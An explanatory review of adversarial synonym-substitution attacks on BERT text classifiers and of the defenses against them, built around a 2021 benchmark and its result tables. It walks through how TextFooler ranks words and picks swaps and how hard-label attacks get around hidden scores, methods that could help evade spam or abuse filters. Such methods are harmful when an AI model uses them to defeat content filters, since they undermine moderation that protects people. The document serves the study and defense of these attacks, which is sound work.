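# Defenses against adversarial word substitution in text classifiers, and how they compare under common tests

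## How word substitution fools a text classifier, and how defenses are scored

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or legitimate mail, or favorable or unfavorable film reviews. A word substitution attack searches for replacement words, close in meaning to the originals, that change the classifier's prediction. A human reader would still put the altered text in its original category, so the new prediction is a mistake. Researchers have proposed many defenses, which are ways of training or running a classifier to make these attacks fail. The published results are hard to compare because most groups tested their defense against a few attacks they chose themselves.

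In an example from *TextAttack*, a software library of published attacks (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a classifier labels the phrase "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. Changing "perfect" to "spotless" makes the classifier label it negative, with a confidence that rounds to 100%. Spam filters and detectors of abusive comments are also classifiers, and the people whose messages they screen have a motive to look for similar swaps.

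### From words to a prediction

Researchers usually test on BERT, a language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018). BERT learned general English by filling in blanked-out words in books and Wikipedia articles totaling about 3.3 billion words. To turn it into a classifier, an engineer adds one output layer and continues the training on labeled examples, a step called fine-tuning. Research on defenses often uses two sets of labeled examples, AG News and IMDB. AG News contains short news items, around 43 words each, on four topics (world, sports, business, and science and technology). IMDB contains film reviews, averaging a little over 200 words, that the classifier must label as positive or negative.

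BERT first splits a text into words and word fragments and looks up an embedding for each, which is the vector of numbers by which the model represents a word. Layers of computation then mix information between these vectors. A special marker at the front of the text ends up with a vector $C$ that represents the text as a whole. The added output layer multiplies $C$ by a table of learned weights and produces one raw score per class, called a logit. Finally a function called softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that sum to one:

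$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 3 and 1 give probabilities of about 88% and 12%, while logits of 6 and 1 give 99.3% and 0.7%. The predicted label is the same in both cases, but the confidence differs. Dividing all logits by a constant, called the temperature, also changes the confidence without changing the label.

"Perfect" and "spotless" have similar meanings but different embeddings. Swapping one for the other therefore makes the model's input jump, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the logits stay the same.

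### A greedy attack, step by step

An attacker can't feasibly try every combination of synonyms, because ten replaceable words with 50 alternatives each already allow about $10^{17}$ versions of a text. Most attackers instead search greedily, settling one word before going on to the next. The standard attack of this type is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues presented in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019). It uses only the class probabilities that the model returns for each submitted text, so it needs no access to the model's internals.

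1. Rank the words. The attacker deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the correct class falls. For a text $X$ with correct class $Y$, the importance of word $w$ is $F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$, where $F_Y$ is the model's probability for $Y$ and $X_{\setminus w}$ is the text without $w$. If the deletion alone changes the label, the rise in the new class's probability counts as well. Function words such as "the" drop out of the list.
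2. Collect candidates for the top-ranked word. These come from its synonym set, the list of replacements allowed for a word. In TextFooler the set holds up to 50 nearest neighbors in a separate collection of embeddings, built so that synonyms lie close together. Candidates with a different part of speech drop out.
3. Filter by sentence similarity. A second model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, converts the original and the altered text into vectors, and the attacker discards any candidate that pushes the two too far apart.
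4. Query the classifier with each surviving candidate. If some of them change the label, the attacker takes the one closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise the attacker keeps the swap that lowers the correct class's probability most and returns to step 2 with the next word on the list.

Take the review "A charming film with a clever script", which a classifier labels positive. All the scores that follow are invented.

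| Text submitted | Probability of "positive" (invented) |
|---|---|
| A charming film with a clever script | 0.96 |
| the same without "charming" | 0.71 |
| the same without "clever" | 0.80 |
| the same without "script" | 0.93 |
| the same without "film" | 0.95 |
| A *delightful* film with a clever script | 0.95 |
| An *enchanting* film with a clever script | 0.91 |
| A *cute* film with a clever script | 0.68 |
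| A cute film with an *ingenious* script | 0.72 |
| A cute film with a *smart* script | 0.63 |
| A cute film with a *cunning* script | 0.44 |
| A cute film with a *crafty* script | 0.37 |

The attack starts with "charming", the word that matters most. Of its candidate replacements, "charm" is excluded because it is a noun, and "seductive" because it fails the similarity filter. None of the other three changes the label, so the attacker keeps "cute", which lowers the probability of a positive label the most, and moves on to "clever". Two replacements for "clever" now push that probability below one half. "Crafty" lowers it more, but suppose the sentence encoder rates "cunning" as closer to the original. The attacker then chooses "cunning", and the classifier labels "A cute film with a cunning script" negative. The attack takes 15 queries to the model, including those for deleting "a" and "with",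 which the table omits.

Most of the loss in accuracy comes from ranking the words by importance. When Jin and colleagues attacked BERT on AG News, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 12.5%. When they altered the same share of words but picked them at random, it fell only to 80.8%. An attacker who cannot find the important words is much weaker, and several defenses score well for that reason.

A weakness of the attack is that its swaps can change a text's meaning. "Cute", for example, is fainter praise than "charming". If the swaps change the label a reader would give, a classifier that changes its label in the same way has made no error. Jin and colleagues had people label a sample of short film reviews before and after alteration, and the two sets of labels agreed 92% of the time. They also found clear mistakes, such as "shows the ransom money" becoming "testify the ransom money". So a small part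 of any reported drop in accuracy probably comes from texts whose correct label has changed.

Three other greedy attacks are often used to test defenses. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) ranks whole sentences before it ranks words, and it mixes misspellings (a dropped letter, a zero for an "o") with swaps for neighboring words. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) ranks words by masking them and takes its candidates from BERT's own predictions for each position, so the candidates depend on the surrounding sentence. Probability weighted word saliency (PWWS), introduced in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019), draws synonyms from the lexical database WordNet and also swaps names for similar names. It sets the order of swaps by combining each word's importance with the drop that its best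 replacement achieves.

TextBugger also fooled commercial systems, changing the output of Amazon's and Microsoft's sentiment services on every IMDB review tested.

### What the attacker can see

TextFooler, BERT-Attack, PWWS and the version of TextBugger that works without the model's internals are score-based attacks, which use the model's class probabilities to choose the next change. A decision-based attack, also called a hard-label attack, uses only the predicted label. *TextDecepter* (2020) points out that the operator of a classifier can easily hide the scores. TextFooler's word ranking then becomes nearly useless, because deleting a single word rarely changes the label and almost every word looks equally unimportant.

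*Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) describes an attack that uses only the classifier's predicted label, not its scores. The attack first substitutes random synonyms in up to 30% of the positions, which often changes the label immediately but badly garbles the text. It then restores original words wherever the label stays wrong without the substitute. Finally, a genetic algorithm recombines a pool of altered texts, favoring those closest in meaning to the original. The paper reports higher success rates than earlier attacks achieved with full access to the scores, so hiding the scores is poor protection against someone who knows this method.

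### Four measures

Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, the first large benchmark of these defenses, scored each one on four quantities.

- Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts classified correctly.
- Accuracy under attack is the share of test texts still classified correctly after an attack has tried to alter each one.
- Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts that the attack turns into errors.
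- Query count is the average number of times the attacker submits a text to the model.

The first three measures are related. An attacker has no reason to change a text that the model already gets wrong, so with clean accuracy $C$ and accuracy under attack $A$ on the same texts, the success rate is $(C - A)/C$. Undefended BERT on AG News had a clean accuracy of 94.5% and an accuracy of 19.1% under TextFooler, which gives a success rate of $75.4/94.5$, or 79.8%. The benchmark's figure is slightly lower, at 79.6%, because Li and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the whole test set but ran the attacks on 1,000 randomly chosen texts, of which BERT must have classified about 936 correctly.

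A bad model can still have a low attack success rate. For example, a classifier that labels every AG News item "sports" has a clean accuracy of 25%, since the four topics are equally common in the test set. Its accuracy under attack is also 25%, and its attack success rate is zero because its label never changes. Clean accuracy therefore has to be reported alongside the other numbers, and a defense that lowers it by several points has a real drawback.

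A higher query count means more work for the attacker. TextFooler needed 317 queries per text against undefended BERT on AG News. But a successful attack stops early, while a failed one continues through the whole word list, so a defense that makes more attacks fail also raises the query count. Part of any rise in query count therefore reflects the same improvement that accuracy under attack already measures.

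Accuracy under attack isn't directly comparable between papers, even when the attack has the same name. Fine-tuned BERT on IMDB kept 13.6% accuracy under TextFooler in Jin and colleagues' original tests and 10.3% in the 2021 benchmark, which limited how much the attacker could change. *Better Robustness by More Coverage* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used a smaller test set and reported between 1.6% and 3.5%. These differences between undefended models are as large as the gains reported for some defenses.

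### Old adversarial texts and fresh attacks

Attacking a model takes hundreds of queries per text, so some researchers take a shortcut: they run the attack once against an ordinary classifier, save the altered texts, and test every defended model on them. Si and colleagues list at least six papers that evaluated defenses this way. Other papers did not specify the evaluation method, and the team had to email some of the authors to find out.

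To check the shortcut, Si and colleagues used TextFooler and PWWS to make a fixed set of adversarial texts against one fine-tuned BERT. Then they fine-tuned BERT again on the same data without any defense, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training. The table gives the new models' accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB and on SST-2, a set of short sentences from film reviews. RoBERTa is a close relative of BERT.

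| Model | IMDB, saved texts | IMDB, fresh attack | SST-2, saved texts | SST-2, fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | 3.5% | 3.5% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| BERT, new seed | 76.6% | 1.6% | 45.4% | 3.5% |
| BERT, another seed | 76.2% | 2.5% | 45.8% | 3.0% |
| RoBERTa, original | 1.8% | 1.8% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| RoBERTa, new seed | 77.5% | 3.5% | 41.6% | 5.8% |

Retraining a model with a new random seed raises accuracy on the saved IMDB texts by more than 70 points, but the gain disappears under a fresh attack. The greedy procedure stops at the first combination of words that crosses one particular model's boundary between classes, usually by a small margin. A second model's boundary is slightly different, so the old text falls back on the correct side. Jin and colleagues had already seen this between different kinds of model, when BERT correctly classified 90% of the IMDB texts that had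 fooled a simpler network.

Testing on saved adversarial texts overstates the benefit of the simplest defense, which is to add adversarial texts to the training data. Si and colleagues found that models trained this way did well on the saved texts but still did poorly against a fresh attack. The training raised BERT's accuracy on IMDB under a fresh TextFooler attack only from 1.6% to 3.1%. A fresh attack is a fairer test but takes longer, so researchers have to save time elsewhere. Si and colleagues attacked 488 IMDB reviews because the full test set of 25,000 would have taken too long.

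Even a fresh attack follows a fixed procedure. TextFooler, for example, uses the scores of the model it attacks but ignores how that model's defense works. An adaptive attack is redesigned with knowledge of the particular defense it faces, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls attempting one a necessary part of any proposal for a defense. If a classifier runs a spell-checker over its input, the standard version of TextBugger would waste many of its queries on misspellings that the checker repairs. An attacker who knew about the checker would swap whole words instead. An adaptive attack can be score-based or decision-based, because the term describes what the attacker knows about the defense, not what the model returns.

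Good adaptive attacks are hard to design, and a defense's own inventors tend to do it badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen defenses they examined. The defenses came from leading machine-learning conferences, and their inventors had already tested nearly all of them with adaptive attacks. Those defenses dealt with small numerical changes to inputs such as images, so the result does not transfer directly to word swaps. But no single attack worked on all of them, and each attack had to be fitted to its target by hand. A standard set of attacks like the one in the 2021 benchmark cannot be fitted to each defense, so its accuracy figures are upper limits on how well a defense would hold against an informed opponent.

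## The 2021 benchmark: its rules and its results

Before 2021, each group that proposed a defense also set the rules for the attack used to test it. The rules differed in where the attacker's synonyms came from, how many words the attacker could change and how many queries it could make. Some groups even gave the defender the attacker's own synonym list. Li and colleagues argued that nobody could tell from the results whether one defense was consistently better than another. They trained BERT with each of eleven defenses and attacked every model under the same limits.

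The limits on which word substitutions are allowed affect an attack's success rate more than its search method does. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) showed this by comparing TextFooler with an older attack that uses a genetic algorithm, which creates new texts from the most damaging ones found so far. TextFooler had the higher published success rate, but it also accepted looser synonyms. It required a cosine similarity of only 0.5 between the embeddings of a word and its replacement, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. The older attack required 0.75. Morris and colleagues ran both searches against BERT on single sentences from film reviews, with the same limits for each. Under TextFooler's loose limits, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of the texts and TextFooler's greedy search on 91.1%. Under much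 stricter limits, the figures were 12.0% and 10.6%. Tightening the limits lowered each search's success rate by more than 80 percentage points, while the two searches differed by less than 4 points under either set of limits.

### Limits on the attacker

Li and colleagues set four limits. The table works them out for a text of average length in each dataset.

| Limit | AG News, 44 words | IMDB, 208 words |
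|---|---|---|
| Similarity of altered text to original | at least 0.84 | at least 0.84 |
| Candidate replacements per word | at most 50 | at most 50 |
| Share of words changed | at most 30%, or 13 words | at most 10%, or 20 words |
| Queries to the model | at most 50 × 44 = 2,200 | at most 50 × 208 = 10,400 |

The researchers chose the second and third limits by experiment. They ran five greedy attacks against undefended BERT, varying one limit while holding the others fixed: TextFooler, TextBugger, BERT-Attack, PWWS and DeepWordBug, which introduces typos instead of substituting words. Accuracy under attack fell as the attacker received more candidates per word, but it hardly fell further beyond 50, so they set the limit there. They chose the caps on changed words in the same way. Most existing attacks had no such cap, and some would change every word in a sentence if necessary.

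The query cap is about 50 queries per word of text, because a greedy attack replaces each word at most once and tries at most 50 candidates for it. The attacks stayed far below this cap. The highest average for any combination of defense and attack was 662 queries on AG News and 2,372 on IMDB.

The similarity threshold came from TextFooler. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) points out that TextFooler's official threshold of 0.841 applies to angular similarity, which uses the angle between two vectors instead of its cosine. The equivalent cosine is 0.878. Li and colleagues describe their 0.84 as a cosine, which would make their filter a little looser than TextFooler's.

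The benchmark also barred defenders from seeing the attacker's synonym set. Several defenses train on synonyms, and three of them scored 11 to 16 points higher under TextFooler on AG News when they had the attacker's list. Li and colleagues therefore built a separate list for the defender from GloVe, a standard set of word embeddings. The attacker's list came from counter-fitted embeddings, which TextFooler normally uses and which, unlike GloVe, are adjusted for synonyms.

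The two lists still overlap a good deal. About 70% of the words in the defender's list also have an entry in the attacker's, and for those words the attacker's list contains 73% of the defender's synonyms. Together, these figures suggest that roughly half of the defender's synonyms are also in the attacker's list, so a defender who trains on synonyms has already seen some of the attacker's swaps. The rule doesn't affect BERT-Attack much, because that attack generates new candidates for each sentence.

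Some defenses classify many randomly altered copies of a text and combine the results. For these defenses, Li and colleagues averaged the copies' logits instead of taking a vote, because a vote doesn't give score-based attackers the scores they need.

### The scores

All figures in the two tables are percentages, and bold marks the highest in each column. The first table covers AG News and includes a one-line description of each method.

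| Method | How it works | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | ordinary fine-tuned BERT | 94.5 | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 |
| Data augmentation | adds attacked texts to the training data | 94.4 | 38.6 | 43.3 | 42.9 |
| MixADA | also trains on blends of two examples | 94.3 | 37.5 | 36.4 | 39.1 |
| PGD-K | trains against harmful small shifts of the embeddings | 94.7 | 24.8 | 26.7 | 39.4 |
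| FreeLB | like PGD-K, but learns from every step of the search for a harmful shift | 94.7 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 43.9 |
| TA-VAT | like FreeLB, with shifts sized word by word | 94.8 | 31.0 | 34.2 | 45.0 |
| InfoBERT | embedding shifts plus a penalty on irrelevant information | **95.1** | 31.8 | 36.3 | 42.4 |
| DNE | trains on random mixtures of synonyms' embeddings | 93.9 | 28.7 | 28.2 | 42.4 |
| ASCC | trains on the most harmful mixture of synonyms' embeddings | 92.3 | 28.2 | 37.0 | 32.7 |
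| SAFER | averages over copies with random synonyms | 94.3 | 31.8 | 41.2 | 39.3 |
| RanMASK | averages over copies with random words hidden | 91.7 | 37.9 | 45.0 | **49.5** |
| FreeLB++ | FreeLB with larger embedding shifts | **95.1** | **51.5** | **55.9** | 41.8 |

The same methods on IMDB:

| Method | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
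| Data augmentation | 91.9 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 7.4 |
| MixADA | 91.9 | 19.0 | 11.5 | 7.6 |
| PGD-K | **93.2** | 26.0 | 18.9 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 93.0 | 29.4 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| TA-VAT | 93.0 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 19.2 |
| InfoBERT | 92.0 | 19.2 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
| DNE | 90.4 | 28.0 | 26.5 | 27.0 |
| ASCC | 87.8 | 19.4 | 14.1 | 11.0 |
| SAFER | 91.5 | 39.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 92.3 | 22.0 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| FreeLB++ | **93.2** | **45.3** | **42.9** | **39.9** |

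Every defense helped against every attack, but none came close to restoring clean accuracy. Under TextFooler, even the best defense, FreeLB++, misclassified almost half of the AG News items that it had classified correctly before the attack, and slightly more than half of the IMDB reviews.

Scores are generally lower on IMDB, which Li and colleagues attribute to the length of the reviews. A longer text gives the attacker more combinations of substitutions to choose from. There are about $6 \times 10^{32}$ ways to pick 13 of 44 words and replace each with one of 50 candidates, but more than $10^{61}$ ways to do the same with 20 of 208 words. So the lower percentage cap on IMDB did not make the attacker's task harder than on AG News.

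FreeLB++ improved accuracy under attack and also raised clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered text, by 0.6 points over undefended BERT on AG News and 1.1 points on IMDB. The other methods that shift embeddings during training also matched or exceeded BERT's clean accuracy, except that InfoBERT lost 0.1 points on IMDB. RanMASK lost 2.8 points on AG News, and ASCC lost 2.2 points there and 4.3 on IMDB. These losses are large relative to BERT's low error rate. On unaltered AG News items, RanMASK raised the error rate from 5.5% to 8.3%, an increase of about half.

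RanMASK's loss of clean accuracy on AG News depends on how many words it hides. Its scores there come from hiding 90% of the words in each copy, which leaves about four words of an average item. When Li and colleagues hid only 5%, clean accuracy returned to 94.5%, the same as without a defense, but accuracy under TextFooler dropped to 21.5%, barely above the undefended model's 19.1%. On IMDB, RanMASK did not reduce clean accuracy, which was 92.3%.

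RanMASK also made attacks slower. TextFooler needed 583 queries per AG News item against RanMASK and 419 against FreeLB++, although it succeeded more often against RanMASK. On IMDB it needed 1,702 queries against SAFER and 1,026 against FreeLB++. The extra queries would matter to an attacker who pays for each one or whose account is blocked after too many. Li and colleagues credit averaging over copies for the robustness of RanMASK and SAFER.

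### Data augmentation as a baseline

Data augmentation, the obvious first defense to try, adds attacked texts with their original labels to the training data. On AG News, it did better against TextFooler than all the more elaborate defenses except FreeLB++, and it lowered clean accuracy by only 0.1 points.

To generate the texts for augmentation, the defender must know the attack in advance. Li and colleagues note that the other defenses in the comparison don't need this knowledge, so the augmentation results assume a better-informed defender. Even with that knowledge, augmentation raised accuracy under BERT-Attack on IMDB only from 5.8% to 7.4%.

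One likely reason is coverage. A few altered versions of each training text are a tiny sample of what an attacker could produce. MixADA, which Si and colleagues proposed, tries to fill the gaps by blending pairs of examples. It takes the model's vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$ for two training texts, along with their labels $y_i$ and $y_j$, and trains on

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

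where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.7$, a sports item and a business item become a point that the model should label 70% sports and 30% business. In the benchmark the blending brought no gain. MixADA tied with plain augmentation under TextFooler on IMDB, was 0.2 points ahead under BERT-Attack there, and scored lower in the other four comparisons.

Other groups disagree about how much augmentation helps. Like Si and colleagues, Morris and colleagues found little benefit. Adding 7,382 TextFooler texts to 9,595 film-review sentences made no significant difference to robustness, averaged over five training runs. Hauser and colleagues had much better results with a method that needs less computation because it doesn't run the attack. They added to each training batch a copy with up to 40% of the words replaced, choosing the words that mattered most to the model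 and drawing replacements at random from a synonym list. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 52.4% on AG News and from 90.5% to 29.8% on short Yelp business reviews. Clean accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the original.

Because random replacement takes little computation, Hauser and colleagues could alter every batch anew. The amount and variety of altered text probably explain much of their method's advantage over those that used fixed sets of saved texts. Their method still relied on knowing something about the attack, because it drew replacements using the same word-similarity threshold as the attacker.

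### How far the ranking holds

FreeLB++ has the highest accuracy under attack in five of the six columns. The exception is BERT-Attack on AG News, where RanMASK classifies 49.5% of the items correctly and FreeLB++ only 41.8%. Six defenses beat FreeLB++ in that column, including data augmentation and FreeLB, the method it was meant to improve. Under BERT-Attack on IMDB, SAFER nearly matches FreeLB++, at 38.5% against 39.9%.

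Some of these gaps could be due to chance. Li and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts per dataset, which gives an accuracy near 40% a margin of error of about 3 points in either direction. SAFER's 1.4-point deficit on IMDB could therefore come from the choice of texts, but RanMASK's 7.7-point lead on AG News is too large for that. The margin doesn't include random variation in training, which can also change a score.

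Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the experiment in *DiffuseDef*. They used the same limits on the attacker, again attacked 1,000 texts, and averaged the results over five random seeds. The table compares accuracy under the TextFooler attack.

| Method | AG News, 2021 | AG News, rerun | IMDB, 2021 | IMDB, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 19.1% | 10.2% | 10.3% | 7.7% |
| InfoBERT | 31.8% | 35.5% | 19.2% | 29.2% |
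| FreeLB++ | 51.5% | 54.7% | 45.3% | 44.2% |

In the rerun, FreeLB++ scored within 3.3 points of its benchmark results under all three attacks on both datasets. But InfoBERT's accuracy under BERT-Attack on IMDB rose from 11.3% in the benchmark to 30.7% in the rerun, which would have moved it from near the bottom of that column to fourth place. The top of the 2021 table therefore looks reliable, but differences of a few points further down are weak evidence that one defense is better than another.

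FreeLB++ was the benchmark team's own method. The team took the settings for rival defenses from the original papers, but for FreeLB++ on AG News they used 30 steps in the search for harmful shifts, the number at which accuracy under attack peaked. Similar tuning could have helped a rival. When the team removed the cap on the size of PGD-K's embedding shifts, that method's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 24.8% to 45.2%. The advantage of FreeLB++ over the older methods of its own family is thus partly due to tuning. Its absolute score is sound, however, since a separate team obtained nearly the same one in the rerun.

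The choice of attacks is another limitation. Li and colleagues tried a genetic search and a particle swarm search, which moves a population of candidate texts toward the best ones found, but dropped both because they were slow and did poorly under the query cap. The genetic search in Morris and colleagues' test used over 3,200 queries for a single sentence, more than the cap allows for a whole news item of average length. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020), a comparison of search algorithms for text attacks, likewise found that genetic and swarm searches do worse than other methods when queries are limited, and that an attacker allowed more queries may do better with a method that uses more of them.

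Li and colleagues justify the cap by arguing that almost no model stays accurate against an attacker with massive numbers of queries. For undefended BERT, the omission probably changes little, since the genetic search beat the greedy one by only 1 to 4 points under equal limits. The tables don't show whether this also holds for defended models, where the greedy search fails more often and a better search has more room to improve on it. Li and colleagues also ran the three attacks in their standard form against every defense, without adapting them to how any defense works.

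The benchmark used one base model and two English datasets, one for topics and one for sentiment. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) calls it "limited in scope" for this reason and extends the comparison to more datasets, tasks and models.

### Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

Li and colleagues chose 50 candidates per word because more candidates did little further damage to BERT's accuracy. That criterion doesn't establish that readers would accept the 50 words as synonyms, and several groups have found that readers mostly would not.

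Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, took words that TextFooler had changed in AG News and looked up each word's 30 nearest neighbors in WordNet. The neighbors came from counter-fitted embeddings, the same kind that the benchmark's attackers used to find substitutes. On average, only 1.2 of the 30 were synonyms, and most of those belonged to a different sense of the word. Another 1.6 were other forms of the same word, such as a plural, and the remaining 27 were neither. When BERT filled in a blanked-out word, as it does in BERT-Attack, on average fewer than 0.5 of the 30 candidates were synonyms.

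WordNet omits some synonyms that a reader might accept and lists others that a reader would reject. For example, it lists "urge" as a synonym of "recommend" in the sense of pushing for something, but "urge" makes no sense in a review that says "I highly recommend it". PWWS takes its candidates straight from WordNet, and Chiang and Lee found that three quarters of its swaps on AG News used a synonym for the wrong sense.

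The similarity filter is supposed to catch such swaps. To test this, Morris and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that TextFooler's changes preserved a passage's meaning. The average was 3.28, between "not sure" and "agree". In one sentence, TextFooler had changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

They then looked for thresholds at which raters would agree, on average, that the meaning was intact. Sentence similarity had to reach 0.98, and the similarity of each word to its replacement had to reach 0.9. The benchmark requires a sentence similarity of only 0.84 and sets no minimum for word similarity. With the stricter thresholds and a grammar checker, TextFooler's success rate against undefended BERT on IMDB fell from 85.0% to 13.9%. That is well below its 51.0% success rate on IMDB against FreeLB++,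 the best defense, under the benchmark's looser rules.

The word threshold reduced attack success the most. When Morris and colleagues removed only that threshold, success on IMDB rose back to 87.1%. It was 45.0% when they removed only the sentence threshold and 15.0% when they removed only the grammar checker.

Hauser and colleagues reached an even harsher verdict. They showed crowd workers single swaps from AG News and Yelp in a few words of context and asked whether the change preserved the meaning. On a scale of 1 to 7, only 24% of TextFooler's swaps scored above 5, which stood for "somewhat agree". For BERT-Attack it was 7%. Most attacks make several swaps, and Hauser and colleagues counted an attack as valid only if every swap was. If a share $q$ of swaps is valid and a successful attack makes $i$ swaps with probability $p(i)$, the share of valid attacks is about

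$$\sum_i p(i)\,q^i$$

With $q = 0.24$, an attack that makes two swaps has about a 6% chance of being valid, and one that makes three has a 1.4% chance. Over the actual mix of attacks, the estimated share of valid ones was roughly 4% for TextFooler and less than 2% for BERT-Attack. The formula treats swaps as independent, which they aren't. Hauser and colleagues think the true shares are lower still, because a reader is less likely to accept a sentence with several changes in it.

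This standard is stricter than a test of accuracy requires. If a review loses some of its meaning but is still plainly favorable, a classifier that labels it unfavorable is wrong. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to label reviews of at most 50 words. Participants labeled unaltered reviews correctly 88.8% of the time, compared with 85.9% after a successful TextFooler attack, a difference that could be due to chance. After BERT-Attack, they were correct 71.1% of the time. Participants also suspected computer involvement in 61.5% of TextFooler's texts, compared with 21.4% of the originals, so these texts would often fail to pass as ordinary writing even though people can still label them correctly.

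Recent attack papers have begun to check labels automatically. *LBA* (2026), for example, reports how many altered texts still receive their true label from the language model GPT-4o. But attacks can still change a text's meaning. In a manual check described in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), 7% of the altered fact-checking texts kept their original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. That attack could delete words as well as replace them, which makes it cruder than TextFooler. Nearly all the texts in the check had also been altered to fool a model with adversarial training, which may require more drastic edits.

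A rough calculation estimates how much invalid texts affect the scores. If a model has clean accuracy $C$ and accuracy under attack $A$, and only a share $v$ of the successful attacks are valid, its corrected accuracy is $C - v(C - A)$. This counts only the valid attacks as errors. The table applies the formula to TextFooler on AG News. The 97% value for $v$ is Dyrmishi and colleagues' 85.9% divided by 88.8%, and the 4% value is Hauser and colleagues' estimate.

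| Share of successful attacks that are valid | No defense | FreeLB++ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, as the benchmark assumes | 19.1% | 51.5% | 32.4 points |
| 97%, if the label must survive | 21.4% | 52.8% | 31.4 points |
| 4%, if every swap must keep the meaning | 91.5% | 93.4% | 1.9 points |

The last row overstates the models' robustness, because an attacker whose text fails the check could keep searching for a better one. Both rates also come from attacks with default settings, and the 97% comes from reviews, not news. Still, the benchmark's TextFooler scores stay almost the same as a measure of whether the classifier gets the label right, but they greatly exaggerate how often a faithful paraphrase fools BERT.

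BERT-Attack's scores need a larger discount under either standard, which matters because this is the one column where FreeLB++ lost badly. The benchmark credits a defense whenever the label stays the same, even if the swaps have turned praise into criticism. RanMASK, which receives about a tenth of the words in each copy of a news item, may keep a label partly because it misses real changes in the text. However, the benchmark restricted BERT-Attack to milder changes than usual by raising its similarity threshold from 0.2 to 0.84, so its texts were probably better than the ones people judged in the surveys. Determining how much of RanMASK's lead is genuine would require human labels for the benchmark's own altered texts.

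## Adversarial training on word embeddings

PGD-K, FreeLB, FreeLB++, TA-VAT and InfoBERT shift the embeddings of a text slightly during training, in a direction that makes the model more likely to err, and train the model to give the correct label anyway. They never replace a word, and the trained model runs like any other BERT classifier. FreeLB++ led five of the benchmark's six columns.

Adversarial training on word embeddings adapts an idea from image classification, where an attacker can change each pixel by a tiny amount. Words can't be changed this way, because there is nothing a tenth of the way from "charming" to "cute", but their embeddings can be changed by any amount.

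### One training update

Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss $L$, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Adversarial training reduces the highest loss that a small shift of the embeddings can cause:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here $X$ is a table whose rows are the embeddings of the words or word fragments in the text, $y$ is the correct label, and $\delta$ is a table of the same shape that is added to $X$. The norm $\|\delta\|$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and $\epsilon$ is its upper limit. The inner maximization searches for the most harmful shift within this limit. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce the average damage from these shifts over the training texts.

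No formula gives the most harmful shift for a deep network, so the training program searches for it in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient $g(\delta_t)$, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves a fixed distance $\alpha$ that way:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\|g(\delta_t)\|}\right)$$

The symbol $\Pi$ stands for projection. If the new shift is larger than $\epsilon$, projection shrinks it to size $\epsilon$ without changing its direction.

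1. Look up the embeddings $X$ of a training text.
2. Add a small random shift $\delta_0$.
3. Compute the loss and its gradient, move the shift by $\alpha$ to increase the loss, and project if necessary.
4. Repeat step 3 until the shift has moved $K$ times.
5. Compute the loss on the shifted embeddings with the original label, and change the weights to reduce it.

If the step size is 0.03, the limit is 0.1, and the search starts from zero and keeps going in one direction, three steps bring the shift to 0.09. The fourth would take it to 0.12, so projection cuts it back to 0.1. With a limit of 0.01, the first step already exceeds the limit, and later steps can change the shift's direction but not enlarge it.

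### Shifts that match no word

BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 words and fragments, so only about 30,000 points in its embedding space correspond to text a person could type. A shifted embedding almost never lands on one of them. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, saw this as an advantage, because it is hard to alter real sentences without changing their label, and shifting the embeddings avoids that problem. They also called their adversary "strictly stronger" than one that edits text, because it can make changes that no edit could. That is true only if the limit on the shift is large enough to reach a synonym's embedding, and the embeddings of two different words usually lie much farther apart than 0.01.

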